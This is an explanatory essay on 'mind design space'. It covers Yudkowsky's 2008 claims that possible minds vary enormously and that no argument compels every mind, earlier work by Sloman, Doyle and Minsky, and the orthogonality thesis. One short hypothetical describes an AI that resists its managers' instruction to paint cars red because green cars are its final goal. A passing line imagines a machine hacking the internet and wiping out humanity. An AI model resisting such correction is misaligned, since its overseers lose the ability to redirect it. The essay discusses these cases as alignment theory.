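# Mind design space and the claim that no argument compels every possible mind

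## What do the two claims say, and where did they come from?

Mind design space is the set of all possible minds. It includes every human, animal, artificial or alien mind that could exist, even those that never will. Writers on artificial intelligence usually picture it as a map on which similar minds lie close together and all human minds fit inside a tiny dot. In June 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky published two blog posts about this map on consecutive days. He was then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the posts, he made one claim about how varied possible minds are and another about persuasion.

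*The Design Space of Minds-In-General* came first, on 25 June according to the *Mind Space* page on LessWrong, a discussion forum that now carries both posts. In it, Yudkowsky claims that possible minds vastly outnumber human-like ones and can differ from one another far more than people do. He concludes that "What will AIs do?" is a trick question, because "AI" does not pick out a natural group as "human" does. It is like a word for everything that isn't a duck. He calls the full range of possible minds "minds-in-general", a term that does not assume a human-like makeup. He advises readers to distrust any sentence that begins with "all minds" or "no minds".

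*No Universally Compelling Arguments* followed on 26 June. A universally compelling argument is one that every possible mind would accept, or act on, once exposed to it. Yudkowsky claims that for every argument, however convincing it seems to us, at least one possible mind would not accept it.

The claim that no argument compels every possible mind is weaker than it may sound. It means that for every argument, there is some possible mind that does not accept it. That mind may be different for each argument, so Yudkowsky does not need a single mind that rejects them all. He also does not say that arguments never or seldom move an AI. He allows that some arguments might compel every neurologically intact human, but denies that this tells us much about other possible minds.

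The claim also applies outside ethics. Yudkowsky opens with two examples, that the sky is blue and that murder is wrong. He thinks some people find permanent disagreement about such things intolerable because it seems to reduce them to personal opinion. He answers that validity, rationality and objectivity must rest on something other than the power to convince every physically possible mind.

The claim that no argument compels every possible mind is ambiguous, because an argument can compel belief without compelling action. A smoker, for example, can accept the case against cigarettes and still smoke. Yudkowsky moves between the two meanings. His main illustration concerns a mind that signals its assent to an argument, but the people he was criticising hoped for commands that no advanced mind could disobey.

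### Whom Yudkowsky was answering

Those people expected any sufficiently advanced AI to find the true morality on its own, so nobody would have to design good goals into it. Yudkowsky describes a severe and a mild version of this view and names people who held each.

In the severe version, the speaker claims to know the one great moral principle already and is sure that every AI must arrive at it. Yudkowsky names Marc Geddes and the science-fiction novelist John C. Wright as examples. He complains that Wright interrupted the climax of the trilogy that begins with *The Golden Age* with tens of pages on a universal morality that must persuade any AI. Yudkowsky admits that he stopped reading at that point, so his account of Wright's argument is incomplete.

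People who hold the mild version say they are too flawed to teach an AI virtue. They hope that a mind created free of human constraints will reach virtue by itself, perhaps of a kind they never imagined. Yudkowsky's examples are John K. Clark, "Richard Hollerith?" (the question mark is his) and "Eliezer1996", meaning himself twelve years earlier, so the post is partly a retraction. He treats this hope more gently than the other version, as a better motive that rests on a mistaken idea of freedom. Two years before the post, he had thanked Clark for comments on a draft about AI risk.

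In 2001, Yudkowsky wanted AIs to be able to improve on the morals of their programmers. "Friendly AI" was his term for AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, and he wrote in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that a truly perfect one would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was. In 2008, he disputed the idea that an AI would have this capacity without anybody building it.

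### Seven years of "minds in general"

The phrase is older than the posts. An early use is in *What is Friendly AI?*, an introductory article from the Singularity Institute that KurzweilAI.net published on 3 May 2001. Its opening section, headed "From Humans to 'Minds in General'", criticizes Hollywood for making AIs hostile in human ways, even having them justify themselves in a speech to the defiant hero. The article attributes this to humans having only ever dealt with other humans, and so assuming that other minds behave as theirs do.

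Six weeks later, in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky set out to find the features of thought that belong to humans alone "rather than minds in general". His longest example is retaliation, which feels to us like the obvious response of any mind but is a product of evolution. A person punched in the nose raises their fists before thinking. An AI without that reflex would have to reason its way to the same response. It would have to infer that the attacker hit its nose on purpose, in order to do damage, and that the target was the AI itself rather than just its nose. It would also have to recognize that it and the attacker were opponents, as in chess, and find grounds for thinking that punching back would make another punch less likely. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI which reinvented retaliation from scratch would be showing incredible genius.

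In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a paper on how to break general intelligence down into working parts, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that "Humans are not good examples of minds-in-general". He argued that people resemble one another so closely because of how evolution builds complex organs. If five independent genes made the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each gene occurred in a fifth of the population, only one person in 3,125 (five to the fifth power) would have a complete eye. Natural selection cannot assemble complex machinery from parts that most members of a species lack, so nearly everyone ends up with the same parts, in the brain as well as the eye. A human engineer designing an AI does not have this restriction, because an engineer can plan several new components at once.

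Yudkowsky (2006) had already described the map in a draft dated 31 August 2006, written for a collection on global catastrophic risks. Its section "The width of mind design space" includes the line that any two AI designs might be less similar to each other than the reader is to a petunia. Oxford University Press published the chapter as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). The first blog post reuses much of this section but changes the map. In the draft, the circle of humans sits inside a circle of all biological life. In the post, the dot of humans sits inside a region of "transhuman" minds, which are smarter than us but still people in some recognisable sense. That region sits inside a larger one of "posthuman" minds, which are whatever transhumans might grow up into. The post also adds the warning about sentences that begin with "all minds".

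Over these years, Yudkowsky came to use the phrase mainly against a different mistake. In 2001 he and his institute used it largely to reassure people, arguing that selfishness and rebellion are products of human evolution, so there is no reason to expect them in an AI that nobody has given them to. (The May 2001 article did also warn against assuming that an AI comes with the good parts of human nature.) By 2006 he saw that second assumption as the chief danger, and wrote that the path to catastrophe lay in a false belief that an AI will be friendly. The same reasoning applies to both mistakes, because the fact that spite or kindness is natural in humans is not, alone, evidence that an AI has it.

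### Possible minds, final goals and the orthogonality thesis

A possible mind is any mind that some arrangement of physical parts would yield, whether or not it is probable or anyone plans to build it. In the same sense, a possible cake is any cake that some recipe would yield, including countless cakes that nobody has baked and nobody would want to eat. LessWrong contrasts unfamiliar minds with human strangers. You can safely assume that a person you have never met knows happiness, sadness and anger, sees and hears, and speaks a language, but you can't safely assume any of this about a mind from elsewhere in mind design space.

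"Mind" is the less precisely defined part of the phrase. In the first post, Yudkowsky counts human brains as minds but not natural selection. He is unsure about AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. Readers complained in the comments that this didn't define the word. The objection is fair, but a rough definition is enough for the two claims.

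A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Someone who works overtime to pay for a trip to see an old friend wants the money as a means and the visit as an end. Two agents with different final goals can behave identically until circumstances change. *What is Friendly AI?* gives the example of an AI that paints cars green in a factory whose managers decide they would rather have red ones. If the AI paints cars green only because customers want cars and it wants them to have what they want, it has a reason to switch to red. If green cars are its final goal, it has a reason to resist, because a future in which it paints cars red contains fewer green cars.

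The orthogonality thesis, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is the claim that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, have more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Similarly, a locksmith's training is as useful to a burglar as to a householder, and further training makes neither of them more honest. One of Bostrom's own examples is an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

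The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

### All, some and most

Much of the later dispute depends on the difference between "all", "some" and "most". For example, "All the passengers on the bus speak French" is a universal claim, and one passenger who speaks no French refutes it. "Some passenger speaks French" is an existential claim, and one French speaker proves it. No single passenger can settle whether most of the passengers speak French, so somebody has to count them or take a fair sample.

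In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that the space of possible minds is so large that universal claims about minds are very risky and existential claims are very safe. A universal claim such as "All minds value kindness" is false if even one possible mind does not value kindness, while an existential claim such as "Some mind is indifferent to kindness" needs only one such mind to be true. His other claim that year, about persuasion, is also existential: for each argument, at least one possible mind would not be persuaded. He did not specify how many.

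What most possible minds are like is a separate question. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a short later restatement of the first claim, notes that people can still consider what properties most designs might have, even though the space is wide. But a claim about most designs needs its own evidence and a way of counting minds, which is difficult. Even a sound answer would not tell us which minds will come to exist, because the process that produces them may favor designs that are rare in the space as a whole.

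### Possible, rational, likely

If we suppose that Bostrom's sand-counter is a brilliant planner, we can ask whether such a mind is possible, whether it would be rational, and whether anyone is likely to build it. People often fail to separate these three questions.

One coherent design would be enough to show that it is possible. The two 2008 posts are directly about whether it is possible, not about the other two questions.

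Whether a sand-counter would be rational depends on what "rational" means. If it means only being skilled at reaching one's ends, a sand-counter could be very rational. Some philosophers hold that certain ends are themselves contrary to reason, in which case the sand-counter might plan superbly and still be making a mistake. Bostrom framed his thesis in terms of intelligence so that he would not have to take a side, since a system can be very powerful even if it falls short of a philosopher's standard of reason.

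Bostrom adds in a footnote that a combination of goal and intelligence may be logically possible without being easy to produce in practice. The philosopher Colin Allen, in his published reply to Yudkowsky's later chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), made the related point that engineers explore only a tiny fraction of design space, and they do it by modifying inherited designs. On that view, a forecast has to start from existing machines.

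## Who described a space of possible minds before 2008?

Researchers were writing about the full range of possible minds more than two decades before Yudkowsky's posts. The best-known early account is *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), by Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher who also worked on AI. Sloman set out what describing the whole space would involve, without trying to describe it all himself, and thought the work would need several disciplines. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) begins its survey of later attempts with Sloman's paper.

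Sloman thought it was a mistake to look for a single boundary between things that have minds and things that don't, as philosophers often had. Systems differ in many ways, and he thought no one difference deserved to be the boundary. For example, a chess program can plan many moves ahead but can't see, while a mouse can see but can't plan nearly so far, so which has the better claim to a mind depends on whether the test is planning or sight.

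Sloman also held that some differences between minds are all or nothing, so minds don't lie on a continuum from something like a thermostat to a person. In *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, Sloman (1996) describes making a system faster as a smooth change, but giving a purely reactive system the ability to deliberate as a jump. A purely reactive agent, which is what he suspects insects are, responds as soon as something triggers it. A deliberative agent can represent several possible actions, compare them and choose one before acting.

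In his 1984 paper, Sloman divides the work into two tasks. The first is to survey what different minds can do, including things that may not show in behaviour, such as recognising a face. The second is to explain those abilities by the underlying virtual machines, which are machines that consist of running software, such as a word processor. Sloman wanted to explain minds the way you would explain how a word processor can undo your last change, by describing the list of past edits it keeps rather than the voltages in the computer's chips.

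### Designs and niches

By the 1990s, Sloman was describing two spaces instead of one. Design space is the set of possible architectures for anything that behaves. By "architecture" he mainly means how a system divides into parts with different jobs, as a large organisation does. Niche space is the set of requirements a design might have to meet. The word "niche" comes from biology, where it means a species' place in its environment.

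How good a design is depends on the niche. A newborn deer can soon run with the herd, so its design is better for escaping predators in the first week of life. A newborn human is helpless but may grow up to be a quantum physicist, so the human design is better for learning things that no ancestor knew. Sloman therefore expects comparisons between architectures to usually produce a list of trade-offs rather than a yes or no.

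Sloman applies this to the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it in writing can't tell it from a human. The test covers a tiny part of niche space. A machine could pass it easily and still be unable to learn to fly an airliner safely or control a robot's movements. He thinks it is silly to argue about which test is correct, because people build and study machines for different reasons.

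He was also interested in how one design can turn into another. A tadpole can become a frog within one lifetime, but he suspected that no treatment would make a frog's egg grow into a giraffe. He did not know whether evolution could get from frogs to giraffes over many generations, perhaps by first returning to a simpler animal. Niches change as well, because living things are part of one another's surroundings. If foxes become faster, rabbits have a new requirement to meet.

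In 1996, Sloman wrote that we know little about the space of possible architectures. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), he still complained that researchers lacked good concepts for comparing designs and requirements. He added that the space of artificial designs is even larger than the space of biological ones, because it is less constrained. He saw the size of the space as a reason to develop better concepts for describing it.

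### Why a mind need not be made of neurons

Putting animals and machines in the same space of minds makes sense only if minds can be made of different materials. The philosophical view called functionalism allows this because it defines a mental state by its causes and effects, whatever the state is made of. Hunger, for example, is roughly the state that a lack of food causes and that leads an animal to look for food and eat it.

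In the 1960s, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that an octopus and a mammal can both be hungry, even though their nervous systems are very different. If different physical states underlie their hunger, hunger can't be identical to one particular kind of brain state. Philosophers use the term "multiple realizability" for the idea that physically different systems can have the same mental state. If an octopus can share a mental state with us, perhaps a computer can too.

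Critics of functionalism dispute that last step, arguing that a computer could have all the right causes and effects and still feel nothing. This objection is less serious for Sloman's project than it may seem, because he classifies systems by what they can do and how they do it, so a planning program belongs in his survey whether or not it feels anything.

Multiple realizability also doesn't mean that every material would work in practice. Sloman thought a software equivalent of an adult human brain might be possible in theory but impossible within human-like limits on weight, size, speed and energy use. He also thought a brain might be too intricate for anyone to assemble directly, in which case it would have to grow.

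### Doyle's study of all possible psychologies

A year before Sloman's paper, the computer scientist Jon Doyle proposed a mathematical study of every possible mind. In *What is Rational Psychology?*, Doyle (1983) named this field after rational mechanics, the mathematical study of motion that Newton began. The field is "rational" because it relies on reasoning instead of experiment, and the minds it studies can be irrational.

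Doyle defines a psychology as a specification of how some agent is structured and behaves, and a mind as the realization of a psychology in an agent. These definitions are so broad that his examples of possible minds include vending machines and "logically omniscient intelligences", which would see every logical consequence of what they believe.

Doyle wanted to classify minds as mathematicians classify groups. A group is a collection of things together with a way of combining them that obeys certain rules. The four quarter-turns of a square form a group, in which one turn followed by another is always one of the four. The hours on a four-hour clock form a group with the same structure, so mathematicians put both in one class, and whatever they prove about the structure of one holds for the other. Doyle hoped that knowing the class of a mind would let us predict its properties in the same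 way.

In *The Foundations of Psychology* (1991), a revision of a 1982 report, Doyle adds other relations between minds. For example, one person's psychology is a more detailed version of a general human psychology. He also asks which kinds of thing can realize a given psychology. On his account, the existing discipline of psychology looks for the psychologies that humans realize, and one aim of AI is to find interesting ones that computers can realize.

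Doyle wanted this study to include minds that the physics of our universe doesn't allow. He pointed out that some facts about whole numbers are easiest to prove using complex numbers, and thought impossible minds might similarly teach us about possible ones. His collection is therefore larger than Yudkowsky's, which contains only physically possible minds. But Doyle offered only a plan for a classification. He admitted that hardly anyone knew which mathematical structures would suit the job, and that some probably had yet to be invented.

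The Czech computer scientist Ivan Havel proposed a simpler picture in 2013, five years after Yudkowsky's posts. His "intelligence space" has one axis for every ability, and each person or machine is a point whose position shows how much of each ability it has. A pocket calculator would be far ahead of us on the arithmetic axis and at zero on most of the others. This is a convenient way to record the results of Sloman's survey of abilities, but it can't replace his search for explanations, because two systems at the same point could work in completely different ways.

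### Would aliens share any of our ideas?

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave reasons to think that very different minds would have some ideas in common. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985) argues that we could converse with intelligent aliens if they wanted to cooperate, because they would think in ways similar to ours. He gives two arguments for this.

Minsky's "economics" argument is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and so needs efficient ways to represent its situation. For example, the features of a scene with 50 features can combine in about a quadrillion ways. A creature that remembered only whole scenes would never see the same one twice, so it could not learn from experience. It would do much better to divide scenes into objects that it can recognise again. Minsky expects aliens to have the concepts of object,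 cause and goal for reasons like this.

Minsky's "sparseness" argument is that some ideas have no close alternatives, so almost any search will find the same ones. He and his student Daniel Bobrow had tested this on Turing machines, which are simple imaginary computers, each defined by a finite set of rules. They began listing all possible machines and watched what the first few thousand did. Some stopped, many erased their input and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols one symbol longer, which Minsky regarded as a form of counting. He concluded that a growing mind would almost certainly find this way of counting before any other.

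He also argued that nobody can change arithmetic just a little. If 139 and 145 were the same number, subtracting 139 from each would make 0 and 6 the same number too. Then 4 plus 5, which is 9, would also be 3, so adding two numbers could give a result smaller than either of them. Mathematicians have uses for such systems, but a shepherd could not rely on one to count sheep.

Minsky called his arguments "very weak". They are strongest for arithmetic, but even there the experiment covered only a few thousand small machines written in one notation, and another notation might have put different processes first. He had no such experiment for objects, causes or goals. He thought that intelligent aliens would solve hard problems as we do, by replacing them with easier ones, because nobody had found another method as powerful, but he admitted that he couldn't prove it.

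Narens (1997) is sceptical of this kind of reasoning. The arguments he knew for the view that technology requires arithmetic seemed to him to amount to "I can't imagine how it could be otherwise". He suggests showing that a concept is not universal by describing a different system of concepts that serves the same purpose and proving that the concept does not follow from it. Minsky's experiment is better evidence than a failure of imagination, but his case for the other concepts is open to Narens's criticism.

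Even if Minsky is right that aliens would share some of our concepts, they might not want the same things. Two chess players understand the game in the same way and want opposite results. Minsky also says that his arguments may apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings are still concerned with survival and control of the physical world. We might not be able to sympathise with what more advanced aliens cared about. His view is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that minds can differ enormously in their goals. But it suggests that minds that develop by searching for simple, useful ideas may be more alike than the size of the whole space would lead us to expect. Researchers now study a similar question in trained neural networks.

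### What the 2008 map left out

Sloman and Doyle would have agreed with Yudkowsky that humans are a poor model for all minds. Doyle called it "groundless chauvinism" to require that people study thinking only in human terms. But Sloman and Doyle wanted to find out how possible minds are organised and how they relate to one another. Yudkowsky drew his map to stop readers from generalising from humans to AIs, so it needed only a tiny dot in a large sphere.

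The map has no axes, and its named regions show only humans and what humans might become. It doesn't show what any design would be good at, which features tend to occur together, or which designs engineers could reach from existing ones. Yampolskiy later made the size of the space more precise by treating minds as software and proving that there are infinitely many, but his proof doesn't show any of this either.

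Some of the missing information would limit how strange a mind can be. On Sloman's account of deliberation, for example, any agent that compares possible actions in advance must be able to represent actions it has not taken. This holds however large the space of minds is and however odd the agent is in other respects.

In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018) borrows Sloman's phrase for a collection that includes aliens, animals that could have evolved but never did, and every AI we might build. He asks how consciousness is distributed through this space, and whether a sufficiently intelligent being would have to be conscious.

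Sloman had already objected to asking which minds are conscious. In his 2010 paper, he argues that "consciousness" is too poorly defined to be useful in science, and gives sleepwalkers as an example. A sleepwalker who gets dressed, opens a door and goes downstairs must have seen the clothes, the door handle and the stairs. Most people would say that anyone who sees things is conscious, but also that anyone asleep is not. Sloman would replace the question of which minds are conscious with many narrower ones, such as which minds can notice that they are bored or remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

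## How does the argument from the size of mind design space work?

In 2008, Yudkowsky gave two reasons for distrusting claims about all minds. The first is biological. People are so alike that they occupy only a dot on his map of possible minds, which makes them a poor sample. The second is arithmetical. There are so many possible minds that almost any claim about all of them is likely to have an exception.

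*The Design Space of Minds-In-General* maps minds-in-general as a sphere. Humans are a dot inside the transhuman region, which lies inside the posthuman region. The rest of the sphere contains all other minds, including AIs too strange to count even as posthuman. Natural selection is outside the sphere because it designs things without being a mind.

One reader asked what it meant to put some AIs outside the posthuman region if humans make AIs. The region probably covers what people might become, which is narrower than what they might build. Another reader asked where cats belong, and suggested a place close to humans, since cats also have an amygdala, a prefrontal cortex and a cerebellum. The 2008 map has no region for animals.

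### Why the human dot is small

Yudkowsky explained the size of the dot in the preceding post, *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. He had already argued in 2002 that natural selection can't assemble an organ from genes that most members of a species lack. The later post adds an explanation of how complex organs can still evolve. Gene A, which is useful on its own, first spreads to nearly the whole species. Gene B, which works only alongside A, then helps almost any animal that has it, so it spreads too, and later gene C does the same. By the time the machinery is complicated, every member of the species has it. It is also hard to change, because a new version of A that would work better alone may break B or C.

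This argument comes from evolutionary psychology. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) used it in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* to defend a universal human nature while accepting that every person is genetically unique.

Yudkowsky allows one exception: males and females can differ in complex ways where selection favours different things in each, because neither sex can drive the other to extinction. One reader proposed another exception, in which a gene helps its carriers while it is rare and harms them once it is common, so it neither dies out nor takes over. The reader gave sickle-cell anaemia as an example, and another replied that it involves a single gene and no complex machinery. A harder case is the cuttlefish *Sepia apama*, in which some males disguise themselves as females. But every male may carry the genes for both forms, just as a man carries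 genes for building a uterus and doesn't grow one.

People with the same mental machinery can also differ greatly in how strongly they respond. Another reader noted that nearly everyone can feel pity. But some people feel far more of it than others, and psychopaths may feel none.

Biology explains well why human minds are close together in mind design space, but we can't use it to work out how far away other possible minds are.

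### Two AIs, a person and a petunia

Yudkowsky says that you might have more in common with a petunia than one AI design has with another. You and the petunia share ATP synthase, a tiny machine in living cells that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. It has hardly changed in two billion years because so many other genes depend on it. No such history forces two AI designs to have any part in common.

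Phil Goetz, who commented on the post, agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but called this argument for it invalid. ATP synthase is a building block, and people can make very different things from the same set of Lego. He offered an obviously wrong parallel argument: English documents all contain the word "the", so two works of literature from different countries might be less alike than *Hamlet* and a restaurant menu. In fact, an English novel usually has much more in common with a Russian novel than *Hamlet* has with a menu.

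Another reader defended Yudkowsky by arguing that evolution locks parts in place once other parts rely on them, while AI designers are free to start again. This explains why living things share components that AIs might not. But it doesn't answer Goetz, because similarity depends on how parts fit together as well as on what they are. It also depends on which traits you compare, so you can be more like a petunia than a chess computer in your molecules and still be more like the computer in your ability to play chess.

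Because of the word "might", a single pair of sufficiently odd AIs would make the petunia comparison true, but this also makes the comparison less informative. When someone asked why two works from different cultures couldn't differ as much as *Hamlet* and a menu, another reader answered that they could but usually don't.

### The trillion-bit argument

Yudkowsky considers only minds whose design fits in a trillion bits or less, a bit being a single 0 or 1. There are two to the trillionth power different strings of a trillion bits. He says that a claim about all these minds has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true.

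He doesn't put this in terms of probability, but doing so makes it easier to see what the argument assumes. Suppose there are N minds and each has a probability p of being an exception to some claim. Suppose also that whether one mind is an exception has no bearing on whether any other is. Each mind then has a probability of 1 − p of fitting the claim, and the probability that all of them fit it is

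(1 − p)^N

If p, the chance that any one mind is an exception, is one in a thousand, a claim about 1,000 minds has a 37% chance of having no exceptions. For 10,000 minds, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. For two to the trillionth power minds, a number with about 301 billion digits, the chance is practically zero even if p is one in a number a million digits long.

The same calculation explains why claims of the form "at least one mind does this" seem so likely to be true. If p is now the chance that any given mind has a property, the probability that at least one of N minds has it is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which gets very close to 1 as N grows. The version of the argument on Arbital, which assumes a billion yes-or-no design choices instead of a trillion bits, applies this point to engineering. Even if most designs have a property we dislike, an engineer may be able to find an unusual design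 without it.

Yudkowsky thinks people make claims about all minds mainly because they imagine themselves in another mind's place and ask what they would do. He grants that this gives the right answer for at least one mind, their own.

### When there can be no exceptions

If p, the chance that a given mind is an exception, is zero, the number of minds makes no difference. One raised to any power is still one, so a claim that can't have exceptions is as certain to hold for two to the trillionth power minds as for two.

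A commenter on the post gave an example from computer science. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop or run for ever. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program. So no mind that a computer could run can be such a checker, however many of these minds there are. Physics rules out some abilities too. No mind on Earth can see a flare on the Sun until about eight minutes after it happens, because the light takes that long to arrive.

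The commenter admitted that the limit on checkers applies to every program, including those that aren't minds, so we learn little about minds in particular from it. As a better example, he suggested that every mind's state changes when it receives an input, which he thought was untrue of rocks. But a rock's state also changes when the sun warms it, so this doesn't separate minds from rocks very well.

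Yudkowsky had left room for such cases when he wrote that some mind has "almost any kind of logically consistent property you care to imagine". The words "logically consistent" matter because people often disagree about whether a property is consistent with being a certain kind of mind. A philosopher who thinks that every fully rational mind must care about morality is in effect claiming that p is zero for fully rational minds. You can't refute this claim by pointing out how many possible minds there are. Similarly, if somebody has proved that the angles of every triangle on a flat surface add up to 180 degrees, the number of triangles is irrelevant, and you would have to find a mistake in the proof or a triangle that is an exception.

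### Defining the exceptions away

The meaning of "mind" matters because some claims about all minds are true by definition. Some readers complained that Yudkowsky had not defined the word, and one of them suggested dropping it and asked why the benevolent AI he hoped to build had to be a "mind". LessWrong's definition of mind space as the exploration of all possible minds doesn't explain what a mind is. Yampolskiy admits that there is no universally accepted definition and uses the working definition of an "instantiated intelligence" with knowledge of its environment. He also restricts his study to minds that can interact with their surroundings and with other minds, which lets him set aside whether things like rocks have minds.

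Yudkowsky was more worried about people who define "mind" too narrowly. He had met some who said that anything that doesn't think as they expect is "by definition" not a mind. That definition makes their claim true but useless. If a machine can plan, deceive people and acquire resources, the people around it will care what it does even if a philosopher refuses to call it a mind.

A definition of "mind" can also be too broad. If every program is a mind, then a pocket calculator is a mind that doesn't care about morality. That exception would not have troubled the people Yudkowsky was arguing with, because they were talking about highly intelligent AIs. An exception counts against their claim only if it is intelligent enough to be one of the AIs they meant. But the more abilities a definition requires, the more other properties may follow from them, and p could be zero for each of those properties.

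### When the exceptions are not independent

The formula also assumes that each mind is an independent chance for the claim to fail. Suppose a factory cuts a million keys from one template, and there is a 10% chance that the template is wrong. The chance that every key fits the lock is 90%. Treating the keys as a million independent chances of failure would wrongly make that chance practically zero.

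A simpler reason minds can fail to be independent is that two different strings of bits may describe the same behaviour. For example, a very simple mind might consist of three bits. The first determines whether the creature moves towards light or away from it, the second determines whether it freezes when it hears a noise, and the third does nothing.

| Bits | In the light | At a noise |
|---|---|---|
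| 000 and 001 | moves away | keeps moving |
| 010 and 011 | moves away | freezes |
| 100 and 101 | moves towards it | keeps moving |
| 110 and 111 | moves towards it | freezes |

There are eight strings but only four behaviours. If each behaviour has an independent 10% chance of being an exception to some claim, the chance of no exceptions is 0.9^4, or 66%. Counting strings instead would give 0.9^8, or 43%, which understates the chance that the claim holds.

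Real programs contain many idle bits, such as code that never runs, but this alone doesn't justify claims about all minds. If 99% of the trillion bits did nothing, the remaining ten billion could still specify two to the ten-billionth power different minds, a number with about three billion digits.

Shared causes are a more serious problem for the argument because they can affect minds that behave quite differently. One later commenter argued that intelligent minds will tend to be curious, cooperative and perhaps altruistic. He reasoned that a mind needs curiosity to become intelligent, and that members of a clever species evolve together and deal with one another repeatedly, which rewards cooperation. The second reason applies only to minds with that kind of history, which a single AI built by engineers would lack. The first is more general, since a mind that never looked for information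 would struggle to learn, although a mind might want information only as a means to something else. Whether or not these reasons succeed, reasons of this kind could support a claim about a very large group of minds.

It is sometimes unclear whether two programs should count as one mind. Another commenter pointed out that you can replace any circuit with a different algorithm that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Somebody replied that the replacement may be far slower, as when an ordinary computer simulates a quantum computer. So the number of minds depends partly on whether a difference in speed makes a different mind.

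### Infinitely many minds

In his 2014 paper, Yampolskiy treats minds as software. Any program is a string of 0s and 1s, which is also a whole number in binary, so each mind corresponds to a whole number. A number can't think by itself, so he adds that a computer must run it. He also notes that not every whole number corresponds to a working mind.

In principle, you could list every mind by going through the whole numbers and keeping those that encode one. This requires a way to test whether a program is a mind. But under Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. If being a mind depends on how a program behaves, then no test for it is reliable for every program. Yampolskiy suggests giving the test an arbitrary time limit, which would make the listing possible but could leave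 out some slow minds.

He then gives two short proofs that there are infinitely many minds. In the first, he takes a mind whose favourite number is N and makes a copy whose favourite number is N + 1. He can repeat this forever, and each copy is a new mind if knowing one different fact is enough to make it so. In the second, he adds a delay after every step of a mind's computation. A delay of one nanosecond gives one mind, two nanoseconds gives another, and so on.

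The proofs are valid if we accept this way of counting, but they show very little about variety. You could prove in the same way that there are infinitely many pancake recipes, by adding one gram of salt, then two, then three. Yampolskiy himself mentions that his way of counting makes you a different mind whenever you learn something. The minds in each of his infinite families could be identical in everything we would want to know about an AI, including whether it was dangerous.

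The infinity also depends on minds having no maximum size. A mind with a fixed amount of memory can't store an unlimited range of favourite numbers, and Yampolskiy accepts that physics may limit the size of any mind that actually runs. If we ignore this limit, humans are a vanishingly small part of the whole, because a human brain has a finite number of possible states. The same is true of any finite collection of minds, however varied, such as all those that fit into a trillion bits.

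### Are most possible minds smarter than we are?

Two years later, in *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) described the space of minds as the set of all possible cognitive algorithms and observed that a human mind can perform only a limited number of these. They drew the bolder conclusion that most possible minds are more intelligent than human minds. They added that Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox had compared this insight to the Copernican revolution, in which astronomers stopped placing the Earth at the centre of the universe.

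The conclusion doesn't follow, because the algorithms humans can't perform may be no cleverer than the ones we can. Similarly, almost all possible books are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, and almost all of those are gibberish. Yampolskiy's own proof with time delays strengthens this objection, since adding more and more delays to a mind as capable as a mouse's gives infinitely many minds that are less intelligent than ours. The comparison with Copernicus doesn't support the conclusion either, because he didn't show that the other planets were larger than the Earth.

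It is hard even to define "most" for infinite collections. You can get infinitely many kind minds by starting with one and changing its favourite number, and infinitely many cruel minds in the same way. You can then pair each kind mind with the cruel mind that has the same favourite number, with none left over on either side.

A limit on size makes the number of minds finite, but we would still have to decide what to count. Suppose the third bit in the toy example now sets the creature's speed, but only if the creature moves towards light. Four of the eight strings, exactly half, produce a creature that moves towards light. But four of the six possible behaviours now involve moving towards light, so "most minds move towards light" is true if we count behaviours and false if we count strings.

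Yampolskiy lists the distribution of minds as a subject for a future science, though he already expects it to highlight the "inhumanity of most possible minds". He may be right, but his proofs that there are infinitely many minds are not evidence for it. Yudkowsky's warning doesn't need any measure of "most". Anyone who says that all AIs will do something, or that none will, needs a reason that covers every possible design, and knowing what humans are like doesn't provide one.

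## Why did writers on AI risk speak of optimization processes instead of minds?

People who hear the word "mind" tend to imagine a person and expect an AI to have a person's motives. To avoid this, some writers on AI risk began to use the term "optimization process". An optimization process is any process that steers events into a small, preferred set of possible outcomes, whether or not it is a mind. A chess program is one because it steers games towards positions in which it wins. Natural selection is another because it produces bodies that survive and reproduce, which almost no other arrangement of the same atoms would do.

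The word "intelligence" causes a similar problem, because someone may feel safer after deciding that a machine is only a mechanism and so isn't really intelligent. In *Optimization*, a post from September 2008, Yudkowsky answered that this distinction wouldn't protect anyone if such a machine hacked into the internet and wiped out humanity.

### How Yudkowsky arrived at the term

In 2002, Yudkowsky warned readers that humans are a poor example of minds-in-general, but he still took the human brain as his starting point for designing an AI. When a reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether he was keeping too close to it, Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would probably be too hard for engineers to build, because they wouldn't understand it while building it. He later called this reply an excuse and compared it to supposing that a flying machine needs feathers because birds have them.

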